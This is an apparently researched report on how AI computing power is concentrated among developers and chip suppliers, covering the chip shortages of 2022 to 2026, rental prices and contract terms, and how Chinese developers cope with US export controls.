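
A shortage of money could also stop the trend. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and already took most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps explain how it could pay for so much compute, but Epoch AI thinks that pace is almost certainly unsustainable. Two years of figures are also weak evidence of a trend.

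The available compute would run out sooner if the other three large developers also competed for it. If the combined share of all five kept growing by a third each year, it would rise from 38% to 100% in a little over three years. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast*, which runs to December 2027, also projected that compute use would concentrate in the leading developers, with shares of 15–20% for the largest two or three.

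### When a supply cut would reach the leaders

Developers with a small share of world compute can increase their compute faster than total chip output grows by renting chips that would otherwise go to others. Once they have most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as total output. A cut in supply would therefore affect them differently before and after that point.

Suppose that chip production stopped. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of world compute, they could in principle quadruple it by taking over three-quarters of everyone else's compute. If they had 84%, taking over every remaining chip would increase their compute by only 19%. An early cut in production would therefore put most of the pressure on smaller users and could drive developers out, while a late cut would mainly slow the leaders, since there would be few other users left to outbid.

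The early case is less extreme in practice because many chips are not open to bidding. Cloud contracts commonly last about five years, and Google and Meta would keep much of their compute for themselves. Leaders that can no longer add chips would also keep making progress. Epoch AI points out that developers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute, and that a constant budget would still buy more and better chips each year as long as factories kept running.

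### Concentration among the suppliers

Total chip output depends on suppliers that are far fewer than the developers they serve. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages of the supply chain using the concentration index, with figures as of July 2026:

| Stage | Largest share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models (one platform) | 19% | 1,149 |
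| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | About 86% | Not calculated |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of the memory, and that market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms. Analysts estimate that Nvidia has 86% of the accelerator market. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), puts Nvidia's share of total computing capacity at a little over 60%. The figures probably differ because Google uses many of its TPUs itself, so they count toward capacity but may not appear in estimates of the chip market.

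Akimitsu argues that the danger with the most concentrated raw materials is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. A 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Gallium, which comes almost entirely from China, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter, but losing the supply would stop production of chips that need it. Accelerators are a large part of a data centre's cost, so both higher prices and lost supply affect developers.

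The low score for AI models is poor evidence of how the whole market divides. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out people using ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy straight from a developer. No provider had a fifth of the usage on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. Chinese models had about 66% of the activity there, yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The OpenRouter figures are still good evidence that programmers who want an alternative have plenty to choose from.

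Akimitsu also uses Epoch AI's counts of frontier models, which are 30 for 2022, 121 for 2023, 168 for 2024, 164 for 2025 and 23 for 2026. The 2026 count covers only the months through July, so it does not show that the field collapsed. The counts must also use a much looser definition of the frontier than one limited to models near the best, since they include 164 models for 2025 alone.

Akimitsu finds that frontier models are becoming more concentrated by country, with the concentration index rising from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. In 2025, when Chinese organisations released 79 of the models and American ones 68, the index was only about 4,000. More than half of the rise therefore depends on the 23 models in the 2026 data, which cover only part of the year.

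### How countries share compute

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in the number of models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs data that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Taiwanese outlet SunMedia (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* that the US share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

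Customs records work well for this because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and cross a border to reach most buyers. Counts of large data centres miss more of the compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that only three of the top 60 were in China in July 2026, but the 60-odd sites it surveyed accounted for only about 27% of deployed compute. An older estimate from Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025, but it covered GPU clusters rather than all chips, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not show that China's share fell.

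China's share is the least certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, putting its total at around 2 million, or 10% of all the chips sold worldwide. At the top of the range, China's share would be closer to 15%. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Assuming that figure covers only computing equipment, it is about a million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, and more if they were newer.

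A foreign developer can rent computing power from an American data centre, so even complete data on where the chips are would not show who uses them.

### Whether scarcity caused the shares

If the largest developers' shares of compute rise during a shortage, that does not prove the shortage caused the rise. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic most likely caused the tight supply in 2026 by buying compute faster than the industry could add it. If so, their growth caused the shortage, at least at first. Popular products and willing investors would have increased their share even if chips had been plentiful.

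The timing also suggests that consolidation can happen without a shortage. The hyperscalers' share of ownership was rising in 2024, while the price of renting an H100 was falling. The five leading developers increased their share in 2025, before supply tightened in 2026. Export controls are a separate cause of China's small share, since they would keep the best American chips from Chinese buyers even if there were enough for everyone.

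A shortage may still have added to these trends, but total shares don't show whether a laboratory lost its chips to a higher bidder or had too few customers to need them. To find out, researchers would need to compare developers with similar products and funding but different access to chips, and see whether those without secure contracts fell behind when supply tightened.

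## What happened to smaller developers in the shortages of 2022 to 2026

AI developers have been through two chip shortages since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither isolates the effect of a shortage, but both show what happened to particular firms. The H100 shortage began in late 2022 and had eased by the middle of 2024. Three well-known small developers stopped trying to build frontier models that year. The 2026 shortage built up over the previous winter and began to ease in November. Price data for the second shortage are much better, and can be used to estimate how much more small buyers paid than large ones.

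### Who got the H100s

Nvidia began shipping the H100 at about the time ChatGPT came out, and for more than a year it couldn't meet demand, mainly because TSMC couldn't package enough of the chips. Nvidia chose which orders to fill first rather than auctioning the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate fairly and avoided sending chips to customers whose data centres weren't ready. In practice this favoured buyers who already had buildings and power.

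The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft each received about 150,000 H100s in 2023, and Google and Amazon about 50,000 each. CoreWeave, the newcomer Nvidia was favouring, received about 40,000.

Small developers mostly had to rent computing power. The hyperscalers were busy with their general cloud business, their own chip designs and a few very large AI customers, so everyone else faced long waits and usage quotas, according to Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026). Rents reached $8 or more per chip-hour. At the big clouds, four H100 servers could cost nearly $300,000 a month, according to Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026). If each server held the usual eight chips, that is more than $12 per chip-hour.

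Some startups responded by signing contracts for several years of computing power. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, recalled at a panel hosted by The Information that startups signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would still exist at the end of them. Nebius sells such deals, but his account does not make the sellers look good.

Other startups got chips through their investors. In 2023, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up a cluster of about 2,500 H100s for companies they backed. In 2026, venture-capital firms were again using access to chips to attract startups (Clark, Woo and colleagues, *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

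### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of a smaller developer and paid to license its technology. The startups stayed in business but stopped competing at the frontier.

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, is the hardest of these cases to blame on a lack of chips. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, with Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors, and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave's help. In early March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of the staff, reportedly paying about $650 million. Inflection had chips and a competitive model, but Pi earned very little, and the company would have had to keep raising money for each new generation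 of models.

Adept, which was building AI agents to operate other software, had raised about $415 million by the time Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team in June 2024. Adept said in its announcement that continuing with its own large models would have meant focusing heavily on fundraising. So compute was a problem for Adept mainly because of its cost.

At Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, talent mattered more than any shortage of chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the startup and one of the best-known researchers in the field. But compute helps explain why Character.AI then stopped training frontier models and relied more on other developers' open ones. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training such models had become too expensive even for a very large startup.

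Money was therefore a more direct cause of these exits than physical scarcity. H100 rents were already falling when the deals took place, which supports this. But scarcity also reduces how much computing power a given sum can buy. Adept's $415 million would have rented about 5,900 H100s for a year at $8 an hour, or about 28,000 at $1.70, the low that one-year contracts later reached. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the $8 rate was for the worst of the shortage and few buyers would have paid it all year. Still, a startup that paid shortage prices in 2023 could easily have run short of money in 2024, after the shortage had eased.

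Joining a large company didn't guarantee Shazeer enough compute either. According to Clark and colleagues, less than two years after returning to Google he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. So a shortage can drive researchers out of a large company too, though Shazeer went to another of the largest developers.

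### The newcomers

New developers were still entering the field while these three were leaving it. Elon Musk's xAI built the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 H100s, in about four months of 2024. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send thousands of H100s reserved for Tesla, his car company, to X and xAI instead. Most new developers can't get chips this way because they have no sister company with chips already reserved.

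Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. SSI raised $1 billion within three months, before it had a product, and later arranged to use Google's TPUs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that summer, with Nvidia among the investors.

These cases show that a newcomer with enough money could enter the field during or soon after a shortage. They are weak evidence about newcomers in general, since few founders can raise a billion dollars on their reputation. The newcomers were also not always independent. SSI relied on chips from Google, a competitor, and xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026. Neither SSI nor Thinking Machines is among the five American developers that Epoch AI ranks highest on compute.

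### How the 2026 shortage developed

The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Rents in October were so low that many analysts expected older chips to become nearly worthless. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, so it knows the market directly but stands to gain somewhat from a shortage.

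Demand for coding agents and AI-generated images and video was rising fast, while higher memory prices held back supply. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in the cost of parts. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned planned clusters, which left fewer chips to rent. In January and February, customers took most of the remaining capacity.

By March, small buyers were struggling to find chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), a tiny order by frontier standards, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some tenants divided up their clusters and sublet them.

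The way cloud companies sell capacity made this worse for small developers. The largest laboratories usually sign for four or five years and for at least 50 megawatts, enough to run at least 24,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Smaller laboratories mostly sign for one to three years. During the shortage, the large laboratories also started buying shorter contracts and renewed leases on older H100s that would otherwise have come back onto the market. Small developers then had to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for capacity that those companies had previously left to them.

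Cloud companies also demanded longer commitments. In April, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that the price of renting Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs $20.6 million, so a three-year minimum commits the customer to about $62 million even if the hourly price stays the same. SemiAnalysis found smaller laboratories agreeing to terms of more than four years and paying over 20% of the total in advance. For those 1,000 chips, a 20% deposit would be about $4 million on a one-year contract and $16 million on a four-year one.

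Large laboratories can get help with these terms. A hyperscaler often signs the lease with a neocloud and resells the computing power to the laboratory. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because the hyperscaler has excellent credit, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. A startup that no hyperscaler wants to back has to find the deposit itself.

### What the largest developers gave up

The shortage also constrained the largest developers. OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, early in 2026 to free computing power for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described "very tough trades" over projects the company was not pursuing for lack of compute. Anthropic counted Claude use during busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits.

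OpenAI and Anthropic lost some customers' goodwill over these measures, but both could keep training new models. A startup with a single product has much less to cut. It can serve fewer customers or do less research, and either makes it harder to raise money for next year's chips.

Anthropic soon found more compute at a rival, xAI, which agreed in early May to rent it Colossus 1. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, the software developer Alderson (2026) thought xAI's rental deals probably had three causes: a real shortage, xAI's skill at building data centres, and SpaceX's wish to show more revenue before going public.

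By November, SpaceX earned more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Meanwhile, Musk was giving less priority to some of the company's own AI projects, such as its image and video generator Grok Imagine, and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

This suggests that owning chips doesn't fully protect a developer from a shortage. Owners don't pay the higher rent, but they forgo that income when they use the chips themselves. At $11 an hour, 100,000 chips would bring in about $9.6 billion a year. A developer whose own models earn less than that on the same chips has a strong reason to rent them out. SpaceX's laboratory still had far more compute than any startup, so it had not left the frontier. But a shortage could lead a middling developer to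 stop competing there by making its chips more valuable to somebody else.

### The search for small sites

The shortage lasted through the summer. By July, Amazon's cloud business had raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia servers by 20%, according to the newsletter ARPU. In August, Anthropic signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra Holdings, a company only seven months old (Hsiao 2026, *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*). So the high prices brought in new suppliers, but in this case the new capacity went to one of the largest buyers.

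By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were not ready, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). Sites of that size hold roughly 10,000 to 14,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. They would suit a serious startup, but startups now had to outbid the industry's two biggest customers for them.

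Startups that rent chips and resell the computing power, often to companies running open-weight models, also struggled. Some began buying their own chips because they found it harder to get enough capacity for their customers, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Owning chips gives them more control, but they have to pay for the hardware up front and bear the loss if its value falls.

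### What it cost to be small

SpaceX's price list gives the clearest measure of how much more small buyers paid. Until late November, SpaceX charged about $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Blackwell chip in a small cluster. Its largest customers, such as Anthropic and Google, paid about $10 to $12, so small buyers paid 25% to 55% more. For 1,000 chips, paying $15 an hour per chip instead of $11 adds about $35 million a year.

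Scarcity probably accounted for most of that gap. Some of it might have had other causes, since a small contract costs more per chip to negotiate and support, and a startup is more likely to stop paying. But *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on SemiAnalysis and press reports, reports that SpaceX then cut the small-cluster price to $10–12, about the same as large customers paid. Those extra costs and risks can't have disappeared in a few weeks. This is only one supplier's asking price, and other suppliers may have treated small customers better or worse.

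Contract length seems to have mattered even more than contract size. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared prices per megawatt from company disclosures and an estimate by the bank HSBC. Nscale and IREN in the table are neoclouds. The last column converts the prices to prices per chip-hour, assuming about 480 of Nvidia's newest chips per megawatt, the ratio SemiAnalysis uses. This conversion is rough because some of the contracts cover other chips.

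| Commitment | Contract | Millions of dollars per megawatt-year | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About 40 | 9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (estimate) | 22–50 | 5.20–11.90 |
| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | Over 20 | Over 4.80 |
| 5 years | Nvidia renting from IREN | 18.2–18.7 | 4.30–4.40 |
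| 5 years | Nscale's average | 13.45 | 3.20 |
| 5 years | Microsoft renting from IREN | 9.7 | 2.30 |

Buyers who committed for a few months paid two to four times as much as those who committed for five years. Part of the difference is due to when they signed. Microsoft signed its contract with IREN in November 2025, when rents were near their lowest. But even the most expensive five-year contract in the table costs less than half as much as CoreWeave's short contracts.

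Anthropic paid a high price in its contract with SpaceX for the freedom to leave. It could afford this because it also had long contracts with other suppliers. A startup that can't assure suppliers it will still exist in five years may have to pay the short-term price for all the computing power it uses.

### Prices fall in November and December

Chip rents began to fall in the autumn. Ornn, which tracks actual rental deals, recorded a 24% drop from mid-October for Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. Rents for the H200 fell 16% from early November. SemiAnalysis told clients in late November that it saw signs that the market was cooling more broadly, according to Parekh.

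Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53. The $5 rate was low for that autumn, but still far above what even newer Blackwell chips had cost in April.

In June the bank JPMorgan had forecast that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American restrictions on Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia would also leave more chips for other customers. SpaceX had a particular reason to cut its prices early, because most of its leases were short and it would soon have to compete with newer chips.

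The fall in prices didn't help every small developer equally. Musk said on November 28 that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He said tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them significantly, and SpaceX's average price was still rising. Musk had an obvious interest in reassuring investors about rents. If his account is right, the fall mainly helped companies that run finished models or train small ones, rather than developers trying to reach the frontier, who need thousands of chips with fast links between them.

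### Startups that had locked in chips

Suppliers were looking for buyers by the end of November. The Information described a sudden excess of supply in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. It then reported in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Faisal (2026) wrote in a summary, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, that one of them was a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month. Training runs come in bursts, so startups can end up paying monthly rent for servers they aren't using.

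Whether an early contract protected a small firm depended mostly on when the firm signed it. A startup that rented 1,000 H100s for a year in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour each, was by March 2026 paying 28% less than the going rate. If it didn't need the chips, it could sublet them for a profit of up to $5.7 million over a year. More importantly, it had chips when many providers had none to offer. But its contract ran out in October 2026, when rents were much higher.

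Startups that signed long contracts during the H100 shortage fared worse. They kept paying 2023 prices while the market fell, and competitors that had waited could rent the same chips for much less. By the spring of 2026, some customers were renewing H100 leases at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. A four-year contract from 2023 would therefore have been competitive again in its last year, if the startup had survived that long.

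Firms that signed long-term chip rentals near the 2026 peak may have done worst. Some long-term rents fell by 30 to 40% within a few weeks, according to Faisal's summary. A startup that signed before such a fall and sublets at the new price recovers only 60 to 70 cents of each dollar it owes. The well-known startup with spare servers can probably absorb that loss, but one with little revenue might not be able to.

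Long contracts therefore protected small firms from being left without chips, but often exposed them to falling prices. A large developer faces the same risk on each contract, but unlike a startup with one big contract, it can spread that risk by signing many at different times. It can also use surplus chips for research or for serving customers. Anthropic handed back older chips while taking over, presumably at a discount, surplus capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought.

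These cases come from brokers, sellers and journalists, who notice firms that trade chips or get acquired. They are less likely to hear about a startup that couldn't get chips and changed its plans.

### Shortages in other industries

Economists have better data on older industries. *Supply Chain Shortages, Large Firms' Market Power, and Inflation* (Franzoni, Giannetti and Tubaldi, 2023) found that large firms coped with shortages better than smaller competitors did, gained market power and raised their markups (the margin of price over cost). One likely reason is that suppliers put their biggest customers first. Large firms can also pay to get around a bottleneck. When shipping was short in 2021, Walmart and Home Depot chartered their own ships, much as Anthropic is now leasing its own data centres.

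Even large companies can lose out in a shortage. In March 2000 a fire damaged a Philips factory in New Mexico that made chips for Nokia and Ericsson, two of the world's largest phone makers. Nokia noticed the problem within days and pressed Philips to make the parts elsewhere. Ericsson reacted weeks later, found little spare capacity left and lost roughly $400 million in sales. Over the following year Nokia's market share rose from about 27% to 30%, and Ericsson's fell from 12% to 9%.

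Stockpiling helped Toyota in the car industry's chip shortage of 2021. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had asked suppliers to keep several months of chips in stock. In 2021 it outsold General Motors in the United States, which no carmaker had done for 90 years, but it too had to cut production once the stocks ran low.

The rents and contract terms of 2026 fit the finding that shortages favour large firms. The closest equivalent to Nokia's quick reaction was signing a lease before the winter of 2025–26, which a small firm could do as well as a large one if it guessed right. Toyota's method of stockpiling chips is harder to copy because computing time cannot be stored. A developer that wants a reserve has to own chips or rent them all year, and small developers lack the money to do that.

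## Chinese and open-weight developers under US chip controls

Chinese developers have been short of the best chips for four years, because the United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022. No other group of AI developers has worked under imposed scarcity for that long. The H100 shortage and the shortage of 2026 each lasted less than two years. Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so their progress largely determines how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

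### Four years of controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, including the new H100. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS banned sales of the H800 to China a year later, and Nvidia replaced it with the much weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips.

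US policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put chip exports worldwide under a tiered licensing system. In May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. It also blocked sales of the H20 to China that spring and allowed them again in the summer. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying American chips.

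Throughout this time Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries, especially in South-East Asia. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) wants limits on remote access to match those on shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies operating there are exempt.

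Twelve million units is not much. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the computing power that data centres can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. A developer can't easily avoid this limit by spreading a training run over several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so the effects will not show before 2027.

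### Who stayed and who left

Eight developers account for most of China's attempts to build frontier language models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, covers five that were still active this year: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was also still active, but 01.AI and Baichuan had dropped out.

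| Developer | Origin | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Established technology company | Previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July |
| ByteDance | Established technology company | Trains the Doubao models and keeps the best ones closed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019, from Tsinghua University | Released GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | Startup, 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong, raising $619 million |
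| DeepSeek | Offshoot of a hedge fund, 2023 | Released V4 and V4.1 models |
| Moonshot | Startup, 2023 | Has the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 01.AI | Startup, 2023 | Gave up very large models in early 2025 |
| Baichuan | Startup, 2023 | Turned to medical models |

Half of these developers started after the controls began, and others have joined them since. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in July 2026 came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, released a trillion-parameter model in February 2026, and *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists it among that winter's notable new designs. If Xiaomi and Ant count as entrants, at least six developers entered after October 2022 and two left. None of the four older developers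 in the table left.

The controls did not shrink the number of Chinese developers, but there might have been more without them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and the boom that followed would have drawn in new companies anyway.

A chip shortage alone does not seem to explain why 01.AI and Baichuan left frontier development. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in 2023 that the company had bought about 18 months' supply of chips ahead of tighter controls. By early 2025, Lee thought only the largest companies could afford to keep training very large models. 01.AI left that work to a joint laboratory with Alibaba and began helping businesses use DeepSeek's models. Baichuan later built one of its medical models on Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies could stop training large models from scratch because stronger rivals were releasing theirs for free. Open release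 may therefore reduce the number of frontier developers, even though it helps everyone who uses the models.

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began, which gave DeepSeek an advantage that most startups lacked. Alibaba and ByteDance had cloud businesses and large profits. Moonshot is harder to explain this way because it had neither, although Alibaba was one of its investors.

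The remaining developers still describe chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on its next models. At the same event, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said the gap between American and Chinese AI might actually be widening.

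Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In Luong's comparison of the largest known training runs from 2025, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, while Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, roughly 3% as many.

### Getting more from each chip

More efficient methods also help the leading developers, so they narrow this gap only if they help developers with few chips more than those with many. Several of the best-known Chinese methods don't clearly do this.

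DeepSeek popularised very large sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, among open-weight developers. A sparse model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The number of operations needed to train a model is approximately:

6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Training it on a given text therefore takes about 3% of the operations that a model using all one trillion would need. One of Alibaba's models uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, and one of MiniMax's uses 10 billion of its 230 billion. But the leading American developers now use such sparse models too, as Luong notes, so using them no longer gives Chinese developers much of an advantage.

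In a worldwide shortage, developers could still build sparse models, but these save computation rather than memory. The chips have to hold all the parameters because any group of them might be needed for the next token. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so the model needs at least 13 chips just to store its parameters. If high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part, as it partly was in 2026, sparse models help less than the savings in computation suggest.

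Lower-precision arithmetic saves both memory and computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers when most developers used 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number needs and lets an H100 do twice as many operations a second. In 2025 Moonshot released a version of K2 with most of its parameters stored in 4 bits, which reduces the minimum needed to hold the model to about seven H100s. Developers could still use these methods during a shortage. However, they can't keep halving the number of bits without losing accuracy, and the leaders' newest Nvidia chips are also designed for 4-bit arithmetic, so the leaders can make similar savings.

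Some developers save compute by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its successes and failures. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, according to Franzen. Developers could still do this in a shortage, but post-training requires compute too, and Z.ai attributed its progress partly to using more compute for it.

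### Learning from stronger models

Training on a stronger model's answers, or distillation, favours followers, since the leader has no better model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion have been enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million output tokens in October 2026 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million, very little compared with the cost of a frontier model.

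Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets followers use several times less compute but doesn't close a tenfold gap. Smaller distilled models lose more of the original model's performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 33.8%.

*GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects newsletter article on how Chinese laboratories keep up, gives distillation less credit and points mainly to Z.ai's skill at post-training and its speed in releasing models. A developer can't copy the practice tasks used in post-training, or the systems for running them at scale, just by collecting answers from a rival's model. But it may be able to buy the tasks, which American data companies are reportedly selling to Chinese laboratories, though the size of this trade is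 unclear.

Followers can also copy ideas. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with much less compute. Leaders can copy followers' ideas too, most easily when the followers publish their work. Followers still need to do research, though. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

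Followers' ability to use distillation depends on whether the leaders keep selling access to their best models. In a worldwide shortage, the leaders might stop, or sell only to selected customers, to save chips for research. Distillation would then become harder when followers needed it most. If the leaders kept selling access, a shortage would make distillation more attractive, because followers need few chips of their own to buy answers.

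### Renting, building and smuggling

Renting computing power abroad was the simplest way for Chinese developers to get round the controls, but it now needs a licence above a low limit. In a worldwide shortage, high prices could shut them out even without a licence requirement, because they would be bidding against OpenAI and Anthropic for the same data centres. Both companies were already looking for small sites in September 2026.

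Smuggling has supplied perhaps a third of China's compute, but it only redistributes existing chips, and it depends on buyers elsewhere who find it profitable to resell them. In a shortage, chips would be worth more to everyone, so smuggled chips would cost more and there would probably be fewer of them. Smuggling would be of little use to developers outside China, since they face no ban on buying chips.

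Domestic chips are the only source of computing power that doesn't take supply from the world market, but China can't yet make enough of them. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. It has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The value of China's domestic chips would depend on what caused the shortage. If demand grew faster than supply, Chinese factories would face the same shortage of memory as everyone else, and the controls would make it worse. If a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, American developers would lose nearly all of their new supply, because they depend on TSMC. Chinese factories might keep running if they could still get memory and spare parts for their machines. China would then have a small domestic chip industry while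 its rivals had almost none, although American developers would start with far more chips installed.

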